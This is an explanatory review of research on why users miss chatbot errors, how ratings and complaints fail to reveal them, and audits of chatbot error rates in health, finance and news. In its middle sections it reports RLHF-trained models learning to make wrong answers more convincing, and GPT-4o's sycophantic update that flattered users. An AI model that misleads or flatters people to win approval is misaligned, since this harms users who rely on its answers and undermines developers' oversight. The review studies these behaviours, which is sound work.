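Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of warmth by giving half the participants a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to continue. A model had rewritten the neutral chatbot's answers in this style, so the facts were the same. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of choosing it. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9. Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of right answers, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's choice often picked another wrong answer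 from the four options.

The estimated effect of warmth was almost as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The researchers stress that only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant, but the effect for right answers only just missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth makes people agree with the chatbot more in general, which does harm in proportion to how often the chatbot is wrong.

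Fluency is the most commonly suspected reason people miss a chatbot's errors, and the hardest to isolate, because nearly everything a chatbot writes is fluent. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and judged wrong answers credible if they were well-formed. They also mixed up criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness and relevance. This fits the idea that good prose hides errors, but the researchers did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones that made the same claims, and tiredness could explain part of the growing reliance on surface features.

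In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants said they understood the AI answers about equally well whether accuracy was high or low, and better than the doctors' replies. They rated the AI answers 4.5 and 4.6 on a five-point scale, against 4.3 for the doctors' replies. An answer's apparent clarity therefore did not help them judge whether it was right.

The conversational format may itself make errors harder to notice. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible, and noticed inaccuracies less well, when they read it as a conversation rather than as static text like an encyclopedia article.

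Lack of subject knowledge surely matters, but the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues don't show how much, because they had no expert group for comparison. Most participants lacked expertise in the exam subjects, and non-experts do barely better than chance on such questions without help, so these participants had almost nothing to judge by except the explanation.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Average familiarity was only about 2 on a seven-point scale, so hardly anybody knew the subjects well. The finding is therefore better understood as a warning about feeling slightly familiar with a subject than about expertise. Slight familiarity may be enough to make a plausible wrong answer seem true.

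In that experiment, 13% of participants neither questioned the chatbot further nor opened another page. Among those who did look elsewhere, opening more pages had no detectable effect on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. This is probably because the researchers had picked the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A quick search could easily turn up a page that agreed with it, and many participants treated agreement between sources as proof. A search might well also turn up pages that support a wrong deadline borrowed from another country's law, but if the chatbot misquoted a price listed on a shop's own website, a search would probably reveal the error at once.

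### Do experts and forewarned readers do better?

Expertise did not protect the first readers in the medical study. Cecil and Freedman broke down their detection rates by background:

| First readers | People | Faulty sections caught, by experts' verdicts | Faulty sections caught, by fact-checkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | 37% | 35% |
| Students in medical training | 6 | 22% | 23% |
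| Medical professionals | 8 | 12% | 11% |

The medical professionals caught the fewest errors. Sections were not randomly assigned to the groups, so some of the difference may come from what each group read, and a few careless or careful individuals can shift the average of six or eight people. But the students and the AI researchers also had to find at least one outside source for each response, while the medical professionals could rely on what they knew. Looking something up quite plausibly made more difference than training did.

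This leaves open how well experts do on facts they use every day. The questions ranged from drug treatments to the cost of care, and a doctor may know little about fees or about a rare disease outside her specialty. None of these experiments tested anyone on material as familiar as the medicines a pharmacist handles every day.

It is also unclear how much a warning helps, because none of the experiments warned one group but not another. A general warning is not enough, since the first readers knew their job was to find errors and still missed most of them. Their guidelines also included an instruction to expect many, if not most, sections to be accurate, which may have made them less watchful.

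Pointing to a particular passage seems to work much better. The adjudicating experts knew that earlier reviewers had disagreed about each excerpt, and before seeing the objections they reported an error in 65% of their judgements. The first readers had marked an error in about 17% of theirs on the same sections. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the warning, because the experts were different people, saw one excerpt at a time and may have found some errors because they expected to. Even with the warning, the experts changed about half of their initial "no error" or "needs research" judgements to an error after reading the comments. They initially chose "needs research" in 12% of all judgements, so experts can't always recognise an error on sight even when they know where to look.

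The doubtful wording that Steyvers and colleagues put into explanations works as a similar warning about a single answer. It helped readers only because it appeared on the answers that were more likely to be wrong. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't show which answers those are. It might lower trust in every answer, and the experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that readers would then reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

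### How users believe they spot errors

When asked how they catch errors, users describe methods that sound reasonable. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT, mainly about how it writes about gender but also about times when it had been wrong. Most said they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially if they knew the subject. One noticed errors on topics they were already researching. Another relied on odd phrasing and sometimes thought "that was a weird way to say it". Others mentioned intuition, whether the answer seemed logical, or a quick Google search.

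After finishing the questions in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 115 of the 199 participants said they had checked answers under certain conditions, 33 said they had always checked, and 51 did not mention checking. Many of the 115 said they checked when an answer sounded wrong. These accounts did not match the recorded behaviour well. Far more than 33 people had looked elsewhere on every question, and the selective checkers did not check wrong answers more often than correct ones. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth, and four of them said it had put them off.

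Knowing the subject and looking up the answer are good ways to spot errors when people can use them. Odd phrasing is a poor clue, because a chatbot can write a wrong deadline as smoothly as a right one. Interviews can't measure how often any of these methods fails, because people can only describe the errors they caught. A user who relies on odd phrasing will remember the oddly phrased errors and conclude that the method works.

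## Are the ratings and complaints of many users better evidence?

A single user reads a few dozen answers and misses most of the errors in them. OpenAI and its competitors hear from millions of users, who together catch some of the errors that one person misses. For other errors, feedback from more users makes the resulting figure more precise but no less misleading.

### What pooling removes

Pooling many people's judgements, for example by averaging their ratings or counting their complaints, helps because random differences between people, such as one reader being tired and another praising everything, balance out over thousands of ratings. But if nearly everyone misses the same error, pooling won't correct it, because most of the judgements are wrong in the same direction.

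Suppose chatbot A gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, always about phone settings, and half the users who get a wrong answer notice the error. Chatbot B is wrong 20% of the time, always about refund deadlines, and only 3% of those users notice. If everyone who notices complains, A gets five complaints per hundred answers and B gets 0.6. There might well be no complaints about either after ten answers from each, but after a million, B will almost certainly look far better even though it is wrong twice as often.

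How the judgements are combined also matters. The table shows how often a group of 25 independent readers of the same answer would raise an alarm under two rules. The 21% is the rate at which single readers caught faulty sections in Cecil and Freedman's medical study, and the other rates are invented.

| Share of readers who report an error | At least 1 of 25 reports it | More than half of 25 report it |
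|---|---|---|
| 60% (a missing phone menu) | nearly 100% | 85% |
| 21% (a faulty medical passage) | 99.7% | under 0.1% |
| 3% (a wrong refund deadline) | 53% | practically 0 |
| 2% (nothing wrong, only false alarms) | 40% | practically 0 |

A majority vote helps only if most readers notice the error. When only 21% notice it, a single reader is much more likely to catch it than a majority of 25. Acting on any single complaint catches nearly all of these errors, but it also flags 40% of correct answers, so somebody has to check every flagged answer. The wrong deadline attracts hardly more complaints than a correct answer. A company would need nearly 4,000 readers of each answer to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart at the usual 5% significance level, but a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user.

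### What thumbs and votes record

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The users who choose to do so may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and most probably click soon after reading. The washing-machine buyer who lost the refund on day 45 could well have pressed thumbs-up on day 12. A thumbs-down can mean that the answer was false, but also that it was too long, that the chatbot refused to help or that the user disliked a true answer.

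Side-by-side votes come from people who read two or more answers to the same question and pick the best. On Chatbot Arena, a well-known public website, visitors type a question and choose between answers from two models. Companies use such votes to rank and advertise their models, and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the people who give this kind of feedback are often untrained and anonymous, and may spend only a minute on a judgement.

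A vote only compares two answers, so one can win even when both are wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) notes that a vote also doesn't record why the voter preferred one answer or how strongly. A company that sees a model win 60% of its votes can't tell whether people found its answers more accurate or just more pleasant to read.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early attempt to find out how much accuracy affects people's ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of fault, and a different group gave the same texts an overall score from one to five. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the first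 group had spotted them.

In a further experiment, hidden instructions made the models sound either assertive or cautious. Hosking and colleagues checked a subset of the answers themselves and found that crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The study combined several crowdworkers' judgements of each answer, but this couldn't remove a bias that most of them shared. The researchers' own checks weren't neutral, since the researchers knew what they were testing for.

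Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. As an attention check, the study included some texts that answered a different question, and crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97% of the time. But they also tended to mark those texts as less factual, although a statement can be true even if it answers the wrong question. Their bad general impression seems to have influenced their judgement of the facts. If so, a good impression probably makes an answer seem more factual, and even ratings specifically for accuracy will partly measure whether people liked the answer.

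### A check of 50 real conversations

People can vote for answers that contain errors even when they care about truth. The PRISM dataset contains survey responses from 1,500 people in 75 countries and their conversations with language models, in which they chose between alternative answers. When asked in the survey how an AI model should behave, 49% said it should be truthful, which was the most common request.

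Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most were about recommendations, feelings or general questions about politics and morals. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of these contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

Most of the errors were plausible. Some numbers were slightly off, and some invented book titles were credited to real authors. Reputable reference works had repeated other wrong figures, so a user who looked them up might have found support. One response understated the death rate from pregnancy in the United States. Someone who cares about the truth could still prefer an answer like that.

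Nine out of twelve is not a usable error rate for today's chatbots. The conversations date from late 2023, so the models are about three years old or older, and a sample of twelve gives a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 95%. The researchers also treated a claim as probably unsubstantiated if they couldn't find a reputable source for it within the half hour, so they may have counted some true but obscure claims as errors. The two bad choices show that voters sometimes prefer the less accurate answer. Finding two in such a small sample means this is unlikely to be very rare, but the sample is too small to show how often it happens.

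### Training a chatbot on approval

If people approve of convincing errors, training on their approval might make a chatbot's errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote computer programs. People judged whether the models' outputs from before and after RLHF were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They earned more when they judged correctly.

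Training barely improved accuracy, but the evaluators accepted many more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

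The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before, but its wrong answers had become harder to fault. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer, and the reward model wasn't given the passage at all. Training therefore rewarded answers that sounded right, because it had little way to reward correct ones. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check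 everything either, but their paper had not mentioned it.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward without becoming more accurate. They didn't rerun the other two setups or repeat the evaluation with people. In the original experiment, people did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues had trained, and approval rose while accuracy hardly moved. But that experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a developer would normally let the model read the full passage it is asked about.

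Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger. They say that training on feedback from a product's own users, rather than from the paid annotators used in standard RLHF, has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt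 that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

OpenAI didn't establish how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Still, the episode shows that users can approve of inaccurate answers, even in a product with hundreds of millions of users. A buyer who wrongly believes that the refund period is 60 days will be pleased when a chatbot agrees, and may give it a thumbs-up.

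Within days, user complaints in the same episode exposed a fault that the trial ratings had not revealed. The flattery was visible on the screen, so people could post examples and compare them. Complaints would have been much less likely to expose a wrong tax deadline given in a single private conversation.

### Reports of factual errors

A report that an answer contains a factual error is more specific than a thumbs-down. OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged factual errors by earlier models, with identifying details removed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published in September with the company's new flagship model, gives two metrics for these conversations: how often the new model's response contains any factual error, and how often it repeats the error the user flagged.

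On these conversations, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was especially large at settings where the model answers quickly with little reasoning. OpenAI warns that the error rates on this set should be much higher than in ordinary use and do not estimate how often ChatGPT hallucinates in production.

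The set leaves out conversations in which nobody noticed an error, so the warning doesn't necessarily mean that the set exaggerates the problem. OpenAI's count of any factual error can include errors that no user would have spotted, but only in conversations where a user had spotted an error or thought they had.

Suppose, for example, that an old model makes 500 errors, of which users notice and flag 100. A new model avoids 80 of the flagged errors but repeats the 400 that nobody noticed. It repeats only 20% of the flagged errors, which looks like a fivefold improvement, but the total number of errors has fallen by just 16%, from 500 to 420. Nothing in the system card suggests that Astra's progress is this uneven. Better reasoning and search would probably reduce both noticed and unnoticed errors, but we can't tell from results on flagged conversations whether they did.

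Such a set can also make comparisons between models unfair. If many of the conversations came from users of GPT-5.6 Sol, the set is partly a collection of that model's failures. A model with different weak spots would do better on it even if it were no more accurate overall. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of its "prior models", so the size of this advantage is unclear.

Some error reports will also be mistaken. In the PRISM conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. Both might use the same button to report an error, so a developer who trained a model to avoid every reported error, without checking the reports first, would make some of its true answers false.

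### What complaints are good for

Users know things a tester doesn't, such as which menus their phone has, and they ask questions no test author would think of. If the errors people report are usually real, as they were in the medical study, complaints are a good way to find errors, even though they can't be used to count them.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) makes a stronger case. The researchers studied 1,000 examples of users criticising an answer during a real conversation, for instance by pointing out a mistake or rephrasing the question. A language model filtered out criticism that reflected personal taste, such as a later request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and kept criticism that would apply to anyone asking the same question. A model then revised each criticised answer twice, once with the user's comment and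 once without.

A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's comment and 70% without it. A small model fixed it in 53% of cases with the comment and 26% without it. The large model could therefore find many of the faults on its own, but it needed users' comments to find others.

Next, a stronger model compared the two revisions of each answer. When only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, this judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that the users' comments were useless. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that a model is worse at judging an answer when it couldn't have corrected the answer itself. In a separate test on answers with planted errors, the large model judged correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided and 72% when it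 needed a comment.

The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. A model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and when a person checked a sample of its decisions, the two agreed well on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. For real conversations, "fixed" also meant that the revision did what the user had asked, so a revision that gave in to a mistaken user could count as a success.

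These results support reading users' comments, not counting their ratings. A comment such as "that menu isn't on my phone" identifies the faulty claim and gives a developer something to check, which a thumbs-down doesn't. However, the study started with conversations in which someone had objected. A better method of reading comments would not find the tenant who missed out on her rent rebate, because she didn't object.

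## How often are everyday answers wrong?

To count all of a chatbot's errors, including those nobody complains about, researchers have to ask it questions and check every answer. Recent studies report headline error rates from under 1% to 90%. The rates differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things as wrong.

### Health

In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published a widely reported audit of chatbots by Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute for Biomedical Innovation and his colleagues. They wrote ten prompts on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They put all 50 to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, an article from CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota. Two experts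 on each subject rated the 250 answers.

The experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, a total of 49.6%. BMJ Future Health's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) explains that an answer was problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The researchers also considered whether an answer was complete and whether it gave unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones, so an answer could be problematic without containing a false claim.

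The researchers designed the prompts to push chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, a common way of looking for weak spots. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives the examples of whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. The raw-milk question assumes that there are benefits, so a chatbot that simply names an amount has accepted a faulty assumption. People do ask such questions, but they also ask more straightforward ones, such as how to treat a blister. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

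Open-ended prompts, which usually called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. This is to be expected, since those answers were longer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

The models were also old. PsyPost, a psychology news site, lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The researchers say chatbots have no access to live data by default, which suggests that they tested without web search. The 49.6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the risk for someone who asks a current chatbot a plain question about a blister.

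The figures are somewhat lower for questions from patients seeking medical advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues, who tested four chatbots on such questions. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o.

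The rosacea study reports "hallucination rates" of 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These are shares of references that the chatbot invented, but a reader could easily mistake them for shares of false medical statements. A chatbot can keep this rate down by citing less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

### Money

The most alarming figure for financial questions comes from Saturn, a British firm with a stake in the result because it provides AI technology to more than 750 financial advice firms. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, on subjects such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. Excluding one retired model, the average pass rate was 43%, so 57% of answers failed.

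Saturn's customers are financial advisers, who benefit if the public distrusts chatbots. The figure may still be right, but this is a reason to look closely at how Saturn marked the answers. It failed any answer that left out a necessary figure, rule, warning or deadline. The washing-machine reply would have failed even with the right refund deadline, because it left out the rule about writing.

All-or-nothing marking produces low pass rates even when answers are fairly good. Suppose an answer needs ten items and a chatbot gets each one right 92% of the time, independently. It passes only 0.92^10, or about 43%, of the time. Saturn's questions won't all have needed ten items, but the example shows that a 57% failure rate doesn't mean 57% of what the chatbots wrote was false.

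Saturn's breakdown of the failures supports this. Missing figures, limits or deadlines accounted for 18.4% of failures, and other kinds of incompleteness for 37.1%. The total, 55.5% of failures, is about 32% of all answers. About 25% of all answers failed for some other reason. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or roughly one in 29 of all answers, and outdated rules for 2.3%, or roughly one in 76.

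Some omissions are as harmful as false claims, but a missing warning may make no difference to someone it doesn't apply to. The pass rate depends heavily on what Saturn considered necessary, and Randall doesn't explain how Saturn decided that, who marked the answers or whether the models could search the web. Even on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, only 54% of answers passed. Strict marking seems a more likely reason than gaps in the models' basic financial knowledge.

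On hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures, the pass rate fell to 12%. The choice of model also made a large difference:

| Models in Saturn's test | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best overall, paid) | 39% |
| Average of paid models | 49% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna at its maximum setting (best free model) | 56% |
| Average of free models | 63% |
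| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 82% |

These comparisons are more informative than the 57%, because every model faced the same questions and the same marking.

*Can AI replace financial advice?*, a podcast from the British consumer organisation Which?, discusses a smaller test in which a journalist asked five AI tools 15 common personal finance questions. Fifteen questions can expose bad mistakes but are too few to establish that a tool is reliable, because even a tool that answered all of them correctly could have a true error rate as high as 18%.

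### News

People look up more than news, but news questions show how well a chatbot handles facts too recent for its training data, as a new price or a changed tax rule might be. From 9 to 22 February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search switched on for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Each day they collected articles from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions for each service. One question was which city was hosting the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia.

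Each chatbot answered 2,100 questions over the two weeks. The error rate was 4.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0% for Grok 4, 6.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 9.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 15.0% for GPT-5 and 31.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead means little, because that model wrote the questions and may have phrased them in ways that suited it.

These error rates understate how often answers are wrong in ordinary use, where nobody supplies five options. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked models the same questions with and without the options and had three language models grade the free answers. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70% or 71% without them, so the error rate more than doubled. Another experiment suggests how much the options can help. With web search off, models still got 51% to 61% of questions right, although blind guessing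 would get 20%. They must have used some background information or ruled out unlikely options.

In other ways, the audit is harsh. In 9.2% of the errors, the chatbot had found the right information but gave its answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. In another 32.7%, it relied on a different source from the one behind the question. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English-language sources put it at 10% to 12%, so a chatbot that answered 10% was marked wrong.

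Such mix-ups and failures to find any useful page together made up 71.5% of the errors. When chatbots had the right page, they rarely misread it.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The mix of news topics explains part of the gap. But the chatbots also tended to use English pages to answer Hindi questions, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers ran the test from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse. An error rate measured in English may therefore understate how often chatbots are wrong when someone asks about a local matter in a language with fewer searchable pages.

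The questions so far were well formed. Real users often start from a mistaken assumption, like a buyer who asks how to use "the 60-day refund period" when the period is 30 days. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article by two of the researchers for a Stanford University institute, describes what happened when they slipped one false detail into each question. They did this for four days of questions from the BBC's US and Canada service and tested four chatbots:

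| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | | 19% |

The same four chatbots had answered 88% to 96% of the accurate questions correctly. Grok 4 noticed fewer of the false details than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude but gave more correct answers, because it often found the right facts through search anyway. Gemini 3 Pro often noticed the false detail and still chose a wrong answer. The most easily misled chatbot based its answer on the false detail 64% of the time.

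The false details were deliberate, so these results don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. That depends on how many questions contain a false assumption. As a hypothetical example, if one question in ten contains one, and a chatbot gets 50% of those questions wrong but 5% of the rest, its overall error rate is 9.5%, nearly double the rate for questions without false assumptions. People who don't know a subject probably make more false assumptions about it, so tests that use only well-formed questions have a serious gap.

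### OpenAI's count on ordinary conversations

Only a chatbot's developer can easily draw questions from all its users' conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI published results for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A language model with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for minor and major errors. Only major errors count towards the answer error rate.

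gpt-5-thinking, with 4.5% of claims wrong and a major error in 4.8% of answers, was the slower model of the new release, built to reason before answering. The fast model, gpt-5-main, handled most ordinary questions. As OpenAI's chart shows, 9.6% of its claims were wrong and 11.6% of its answers contained a major error. For GPT-4o, the fast model it replaced, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. Even with browsing on, then, about one answer in nine from the new fast model contained a major error.

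To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly find more errors than the people did. That is plausible, since people who check text for a living also miss many errors. But OpenAI was judging the grader that produced its own results, and 75% agreement is hard to reconcile with the published error rates.

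The 75% agreement between people and the grader doesn't tell us how accurate the grader is on ordinary claims, so the true error rates could be higher or lower than those OpenAI published. The sample people checked probably contained an unusually large share of suspected errors, or they could choose a verdict such as "unsure". Suppose instead that they checked an ordinary sample of claims from gpt-5-main, of which the grader called 9.6% wrong. Rejecting all of those verdicts would explain at most 9.6 percentage points of the 25% disagreement, so people would also have had to mark as wrong at least another 15% of the claims, all of which the grader had accepted. They would then have reported more errors than the grader, which fits badly with OpenAI's conclusion.

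"Representative" also means representative of everything people do with ChatGPT. If the sample included requests to polish an email, many answers would have had few facts to get wrong, and the error rate for everyday questions would be higher than the average. But answers to simple questions may contain fewer errors than long research reports. The averages don't show which effect is larger.

### The figures for GPT-5.2

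OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) described similar measurements for a newer model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. According to Aigazine, a technology news site, 0.8% of its claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers contained a major error, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for the previous version, GPT-5.1 Thinking.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), supports the answer figures. It reports that, with search on, grading models found no errors in 93.9% of the new model's answers and 91.2% of its predecessor's, which leaves 6.1% and 8.8% with errors. The small difference for GPT-5.2 may come from its settings, since OpenAI tested it at the highest level of reasoning available.

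The August and December results don't form a trend, although the methods sound alike. GPT-5 Thinking appears in both:

| Test of GPT-5 Thinking | Claims wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025, as Aigazine reports | 1.1% | 7.3% |

From August to December, the share of claims that were wrong fell by three quarters, while the share of answers with a major error rose by half. In August, an average answer contained 7.2 correct claims, so a hundred answers contained about 34 wrong claims, but only about five had a major error. If answers were the same length in December, a hundred would contain about eight wrong claims, and nearly all of these would have to be major errors in separate answers. This is hard to explain by a change in the model alone. The grader may have stopped counting many minor errors, or the prompts may have led to much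 longer answers. OpenAI also notes that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions, which may differ from those at launch.

The August and December figures therefore don't show whether the models got better or worse. The rate of false claims fell more than fivefold, from 4.5% to 0.8%, while the share of answers containing errors rose from 4.8% to 5.8%. Comparisons between models in the same test are safer. They suggest a real but smaller improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, with about 30% fewer answers containing errors.

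OpenAI also reports that with browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five areas, including finance and tax, law and regulation, and news. This rate is also per claim, so the share of answers with an error could be several times higher.

### Why the results are so far apart

The table shows the share of whole answers that failed in each test.

| Subject and source | Questions | Models and test date | What counted as a failure | Answers that failed |
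|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, CIDRAP | 50 prompts that invite misinformation | Five chatbots, February 2025 | Could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 49.6% |
| Money, Randall | 121 questions, some very hard | 17 models, published September 2026 | Anything necessary missing or wrong | 57% |
| News, Suzgun and colleagues | 2,100 multiple-choice questions | Six chatbots with search, February 2026 | Wrong option | 4.4% to 31.0% |
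| News, Suzgun and colleagues | One day's questions without options | The same six, April 2026 | Meaning differs from the correct answer | About 29% to 30% |
| News, Stanford HAI | Questions with one false detail | Four of the six, February 2026 | Wrong option | 30% to 81% |
| All uses, OpenAI | Representative ChatGPT prompts | gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main with search, published August 2025 | At least one major error | 4.8% and 11.6% |
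| All uses, OpenAI | ChatGPT queries | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, published December 2025 | Any error the grading models found | 6.1% |

Comparisons within a single study best show what causes the spread, because most other conditions stay the same. Changing only the definition of a failure can change the failure rate severalfold. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on Forum AI's test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. In the study of patients' questions, Claude's failure rate falls from 21.6% to 5% if only unsafe answers count.

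The unit of measurement matters even more. GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate is 0.8% when counted by claim and 5.8%, about seven times as high, when counted by answer. Someone deciding whether to act on a whole answer needs the per-answer rate.

The choice of questions can have a similar effect. In Saturn's test the failure rate was 46% on easy questions and 88% on hard ones, so the average depends on how many of each Saturn included. Chatbots can also do better on standard test questions than on real ones. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking with browsing on got 1% or less of its claims wrong on prompts from two public collections, compared with 4.5% on real traffic, though the grading also differed.

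OpenAI reports that search roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers that contained errors, from 12.0% to 6.1%. The reduction was smaller for GPT-5.1 Thinking, from 12.7% to 8.8%. Search made a much larger difference in the news audit, as expected for questions about same-day events. A test without search may therefore be a poor guide to a chatbot that normally uses it, and vice versa.

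Newer models usually do better, but a recent release date doesn't guarantee accuracy. gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking came out together, yet gpt-5-main, the faster model, gave more than twice as many answers with a major error. Many people use whichever model a free account gives them, so results for a company's best model at its highest setting may overstate the accuracy of the answers they get.

We can't separate the effect of who measured the error rates from the effect of how they did it, because in the results described here no outside group has run OpenAI's and Saturn's tests on the same models. OpenAI reports some of the lowest rates for its own product, and Saturn reports a very high one for products that compete with its customers. Each could have reached its result honestly, by choosing defensible questions and rules. Academic researchers have less at stake commercially, but a surprising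 failure rate gets them more attention.

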